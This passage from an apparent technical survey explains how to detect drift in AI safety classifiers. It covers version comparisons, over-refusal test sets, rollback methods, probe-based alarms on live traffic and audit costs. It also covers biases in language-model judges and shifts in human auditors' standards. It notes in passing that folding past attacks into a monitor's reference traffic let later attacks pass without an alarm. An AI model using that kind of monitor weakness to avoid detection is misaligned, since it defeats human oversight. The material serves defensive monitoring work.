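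If the first version of a classifier flagged 300 messages in a fixed set and the current version flags 450, the classifier has changed. The net increase can hide changes in both directions, so it is better to count the messages on which the two versions disagree. For example, the current version might flag 200 messages that the first allowed and allow 50 that the first flagged. Reviewers then need to read only those 250 messages to find out whether the category has widened or the classifier has corrected old mistakes.

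Each new version should be compared with the first version rather than the previous one. If each update adds 20 flags, the change between consecutive versions is small, but the total reaches 400 after 20 updates. Successive models also tend to share errors, which is why the high agreement rates in CREAM were weak evidence. The operator has to freeze everything the first version depends on, including any language model that supplies its embeddings. Otherwise the reference can break, as it did in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues.

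Disagreement on new traffic is harder to interpret. Piet and colleagues' fixed jailbreak detector missed attacks that the retrained ones caught, so growing disagreement between an old and a new version can mean that the new one has improved. Testing on an archive avoids this problem but misses the kinds of text people have only recently begun to write.

A gold set adds true labels, which can reveal widening if the operator scores the set by subcategory. Suppose 40 of its 2,000 harmless messages are about quarry blasting. In June the classifier wrongly flags 1 of these and 19 of the others. In December it wrongly flags 16 of them and 4 of the others. The overall false positive rate is 1% both times, but the rate for quarry blasting rises from 2.5% to 40%.

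Two public test sets focus on harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these in ten groups, including a question about how to kill a Python process, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 of these, including an especially hard subset of about 1,000, along with 600 harmful prompts. Both sets were made to measure how often chatbots refuse, but classifiers can be tested on the same prompts.

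To detect widening, an operator should report the share of harmless prompts flagged in each group, rather than a single F1 score like Sangfor's. Each group in XSTest has only 25 prompts, so one prompt changes a group's score by four percentage points. OR-Bench is large enough for finer comparisons, but language models wrote and screened its prompts, and some of the labels may be wrong. Neither set can be used to estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because both consist of prompts chosen to be difficult for models. An operator worried about a specific topic, such as quarry blasting, would still have to write test questions about it.

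### Tracing drift to its source

These tests show that a category has moved, but not which training examples moved it. For word lists, McIntosh and Curran's 2009 filter gives a clue by comparing each candidate with the oldest and the newest entries:

$$\text{drift}(x)=\frac{\text{average similarity of } x \text{ to the first } n \text{ entries}}{\text{average similarity of } x \text{ to the latest } m \text{ entries}}$$

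A low value means that $x$ fits the current list better than the original one. A developer could calculate the same ratio for newly flagged messages, using the similarity of their embeddings. A question about quarry blasting might have a similarity of 0.3 to the seeds and 0.8 to last month's flags, which gives 0.38. A reworded bomb recipe with similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 would get 0.86. But a recipe in classical Chinese might also be far from the seeds, so a low ratio is a reason for someone to read the message, not to delete it. The evidence that the filter works comes from word lists.

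*Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction* (Li, He and colleagues, 2018) presents a later method that looks for "drifting points", the entries that lead to wrong ones being added. The main test used Probase, a collection of statements such as "a dog is an animal" that a program had extracted from web pages. The program used statements it had already extracted to interpret ambiguous sentences. Once it had extracted "a chicken is an animal", it could misread "food from animals such as pork, beef and chicken" and list pork and beef as animals. More than 90% of the statements from the first round were correct, but after five rounds fewer than half of all the statements were correct.

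"Chicken" belongs on the list of animals even though it brought in wrong entries. Other drifting points are themselves mistakes, such as New York on a list of countries. The method treats the two differently:

1. A classifier estimates whether each entry is a correct entry that causes drift, a wrong entry that causes drift, or neither. Its evidence includes whether the words that an entry brought in resemble those found in the first round.
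2. If the entry is wrong, the method withdraws everything extracted because of it.
3. If the entry is correct, the method reconsiders each sentence that the program interpreted with its help. In the sentence about pork, "food" scores 2.47 as the category and "animal" 0.53, so the method withdraws that extraction.
4. When an entry has no remaining support, the method removes it and then checks whatever it had brought in.

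Li and colleagues checked the result against about 10,500 hand-labelled entries in 20 categories. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Wrong entries removed | Removed entries that were wrong | Correct entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | 15.7 | 91.2 | 98.3 |
| Ranking entries and dropping the lowest | 58.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| Drifting points | 91.5 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

On two further datasets, the method removed 90% and 87% of the wrong entries, and 94% and 92% of the entries it removed were wrong. Mutual exclusion alone did much worse. But the method still depends on mutual exclusion, because its rules for labelling its own training examples need categories that cannot overlap, and many safety categories do overlap.

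Rollback also needs a record of which entry led to which. A neural classifier leaves no such record, since every training example can affect every later label. A developer could store each self-label with the classifier version that produced it and the most similar training examples at the time. After finding a bad batch, they could delete it along with the labels from later versions, and retrain from there. This would be a much cruder rollback than the one Li and colleagues tested.

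### Alarms on live traffic

*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a monitor for live traffic that needs human or model labels for setup but not while it runs. It adds two probes to a safety classifier. Each is a small linear model that reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that the current verdict is correct. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is missing something harmful, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is flagging something harmless. Correcting the classifier's verdicts with two separate probes gave more accurate results than using a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

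If the probe for unsafe verdicts is calibrated on current traffic, its average estimate $S$ equals the classifier's precision:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid \text{verdict unsafe}]=P(\text{verdict correct}\mid \text{verdict unsafe})$$

If the probe is calibrated, a fall in its average score on flagged items from 0.90 to 0.75 would mean that a quarter of the flags are wrong instead of a tenth. But the probe may not stay calibrated once the traffic changes.

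The monitor counts how often a probe's estimate falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95, separately for each verdict. It compares each count with a reference rate from 2,000 messages of normal traffic, using a running total that rises with every such event and falls with every other message. In a simple version of the calculation, with $p_0$ the reference rate and $p_1$ a higher rate worth detecting, the total after message $t$ is

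$$G_t=\max\left(0,\;G_{t-1}+\log\frac{P(x_t\mid p_1)}{P(x_t\mid p_0)}\right)$$

where $x_t$ records whether the event occurred. With $p_0=5\%$ and $p_1=10\%$, each event adds 0.69 and each other message subtracts 0.05. At the normal rate the total keeps returning to zero. At 10% it gains about 0.02 per message and would pass an alarm threshold of 5 after roughly 240 messages.

The researchers simulated attacks by mixing a new category of harm into ordinary traffic, gradually increasing its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 messages. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the attack made up 11.5% of traffic. On clean traffic it raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs, or 15.6%. At that rate, a service handling 19,000 messages an hour would have a false alarm about every six hours. All 90 clean runs came from one stream of messages, so they are weaker evidence about other traffic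 than 90 independent samples would be.

A simpler monitor, which compared the whole distribution of the classifier's scores with an earlier one, also detected every attack with no false alarms in the same 90 runs. It reacted slightly later, when attacks made up 13.4% of traffic. It can detect a shift in scores from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves average confidence unchanged. But it only detects that scores have changed and doesn't estimate how many verdicts are wrong.

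There is much less evidence on over-blocking. None of the ten attack categories produced more false flags than misses, so the researchers constructed two campaigns for the test. In each, they added more and more messages to the traffic that the classifier blocked but a judge considered safe. The judge was a language model in the first campaign and the dataset's human labellers in the second. The monitor raised an alarm in all 20 runs, typically when these messages made up 5.7% of traffic.

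That is a test of distribution shift, because the classifier stayed the same and received more of the messages it already got wrong. In category drift, the classifier itself changes, and so does the internal state that the probes read. The paper refits the probes after retraining the classifier, which requires labels. A loop that retrains weekly would therefore need new labels for the monitor each week. If those were self-labels, the probes would learn to treat the classifier's mistakes as correct.

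Updating the reference can also hide a problem. In another test, the researchers exposed the monitor to a series of attacks and, after each successful repair, added the attack to the reference traffic that counted as normal. In two of five such series, a later attack raised no alarm. By then, attack messages made up 54% of the reference traffic in one series and 43% in the other.

### What an audit costs

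An alarm is useful only if someone then checks the labels. The tests in *Regime-Conditional Verification* used a median of 600 labels to resolve an alarm and as many as 1,500. Establishing that a false positive rate is low takes more. If people check $n$ randomly chosen harmless messages and find that the classifier flagged none, the highest rate $p$ compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

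$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no errors in 3,000 messages puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.1%. A single error in 3,000 would raise that limit to 0.16%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 messages with no errors. A human preference label costs a dollar or more, so 3,000 would cost at least $3,000.

Detecting an increase in the error rate takes more messages than establishing an upper limit on it. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of errors in 3,000 messages rises from three to six, but six or more errors would occur about 8% of the time even at the old rate. With 20,000 messages, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which are easy to tell apart. Small subcategories of a gold set have the same problem. If a classifier flags none of 40 questions about quarry blasting, its true flag rate on such questions could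 still be 7%.

Auditing flagged messages measures the false positive rate far more efficiently than auditing random harmless messages, because every false positive is a flagged message. Suppose a classifier screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and flags 800 harmful ones and 1,200 harmless ones. An audit of 300 random flags would find about 180 false positives. The operator could conclude that 55% to 65% of all flags are wrong, and therefore that the false positive rate is between 0.11% and 0.13%. A random sample of 300 harmless messages would probably contain no false positives at all.

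Such an audit measures only precision, so it does not detect narrowing. If the classifier later flags only 400 harmful and 600 harmless messages, its precision is still 40%, although it now misses 600 harmful messages instead of 200. The number of flags has halved, but the operator may conclude that people are sending fewer harmful messages. To find the missed messages, people have to read some of the 999,000 that the classifier let through. Only 0.06% of these are harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 has a 17% chance of containing none.

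### Distortions in a language model's labels

At these numbers, auditors may want to have a language model do the audit. *Regime-Conditional Verification* did this with GPT-5-Nano as the judge, and on the dataset used for the alarm tests, its labels matched the human ones 93% of the time. Whether that is good enough for measuring drift depends on where the other 7% occur.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater labeled 6% and 10% of those same groups as toxic. Changing "you" to "they" in comments lowered the number that Haiku flagged, so the word itself was partly responsible for the toxic labels.

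Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so this bias created a trend. With each level of reply, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points in Haiku's labels but fell by 0.12 points in the human raters' labels. The distortion grew when Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic.

If a judge's errors are spread evenly, they only weaken a trend. A judge that recognises 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others would measure three quarters of any real increase. Uneven errors can create an increase or reverse one, and overall agreement doesn't show which kind a judge makes. Cohen's $\kappa$ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Yue and Vance calculate that a judge with a $\kappa$ of 0.9 could still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Correcting for the judge's average error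 rates more than doubled Haiku's false trend, to 2.02 points.

The same bias could hide widening in an audit. If a classifier started to flag harmless comments because they address someone directly, Haiku would often confirm those flags, and precision would appear steady. This bias may matter less for chatbots, because in a set of conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku was no more likely to flag a harmless turn if it contained "you". But an operator usually won't know in advance which feature misleads the judge.

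Yue and Vance's remedy keeps the model's labels but uses human labels to correct them. For a count, such as the number of harmful messages in an archive, the estimate is

$$\hat t=\sum_i p_i+\sum_{i\ \text{labelled by people}}\frac{Z_i-p_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that message $i$ is harmful, $Z_i$ is the human label (1 or 0), and $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the procedure selected the message for labelling. Suppose a message has a predicted probability of 2% and a one-in-ten chance of selection, and a person finds it harmful. It adds 9.8 to the second sum, to account for similar messages that nobody read. On average the corrections cancel the prediction errors, however bad the predictions are.

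People should read messages more often when the model is uncertain about them. For a simple count, the best selection probability is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, so a message scored at 50% should be about five times as likely to be selected as one at 1%. Yue and Vance also choose a fixed share of the labeled messages uniformly at random, so a message that the model confidently misjudges can still reach a human. This makes the method suitable for detecting narrowing, where the missed messages may all have low scores.

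In simulations on comments that people had already labelled, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. Estimating a very rare harm could take many more. The labels would also be of little use if the people supplying them had changed their minds about what counts as harmful.

### When the auditors' standard moves

People's categories can widen too. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

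Moderators could be prone to the same effect. As a classifier blocks more of the obvious harm, moderators auditing the remaining content see fewer clear cases and may start to treat questions about fireworks as harmful. If the classifier's category has widened in the same direction, the classifier will appear accurate in the audit.

The direction of the shift depends partly on whether people get feedback. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues again found that people without feedback widened the category when its members became rare. People who got feedback after each answer instead became less willing to say they had seen a rare item, and missed more of them. Telling auditors whether they were right may therefore lead them to narrow the category instead of widening it. Both papers mostly concern quick judgements of simple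 images or short texts, and a written policy with examples might keep moderators more consistent.

An operator can test whether a category has widened by including old messages in new audits without showing their earlier labels. If auditors called 60 of 200 borderline messages harmful in March and call 85 of the same 200 harmful in September, their standard has broadened. Adding enough known harmful messages to each batch to keep their proportion constant should prevent the decline in harmful examples that Levari and colleagues identified as a cause of widening.

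Auditors may also change their standard because they understand the problem better. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners graded language model outputs and used their grades to build automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade, but grading made them revise the criteria, often because an output raised a case they had not considered. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

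If auditors of an explosives classifier read 50 questions about home-made fireworks and decide that some should count as harmful, they have changed the policy, and the old gold labels need rechecking. An operator who stores the policy's wording with every label can find the labels that the new wording affects. Without that record, when the classifier disagrees with an old gold label, either could be out of date.
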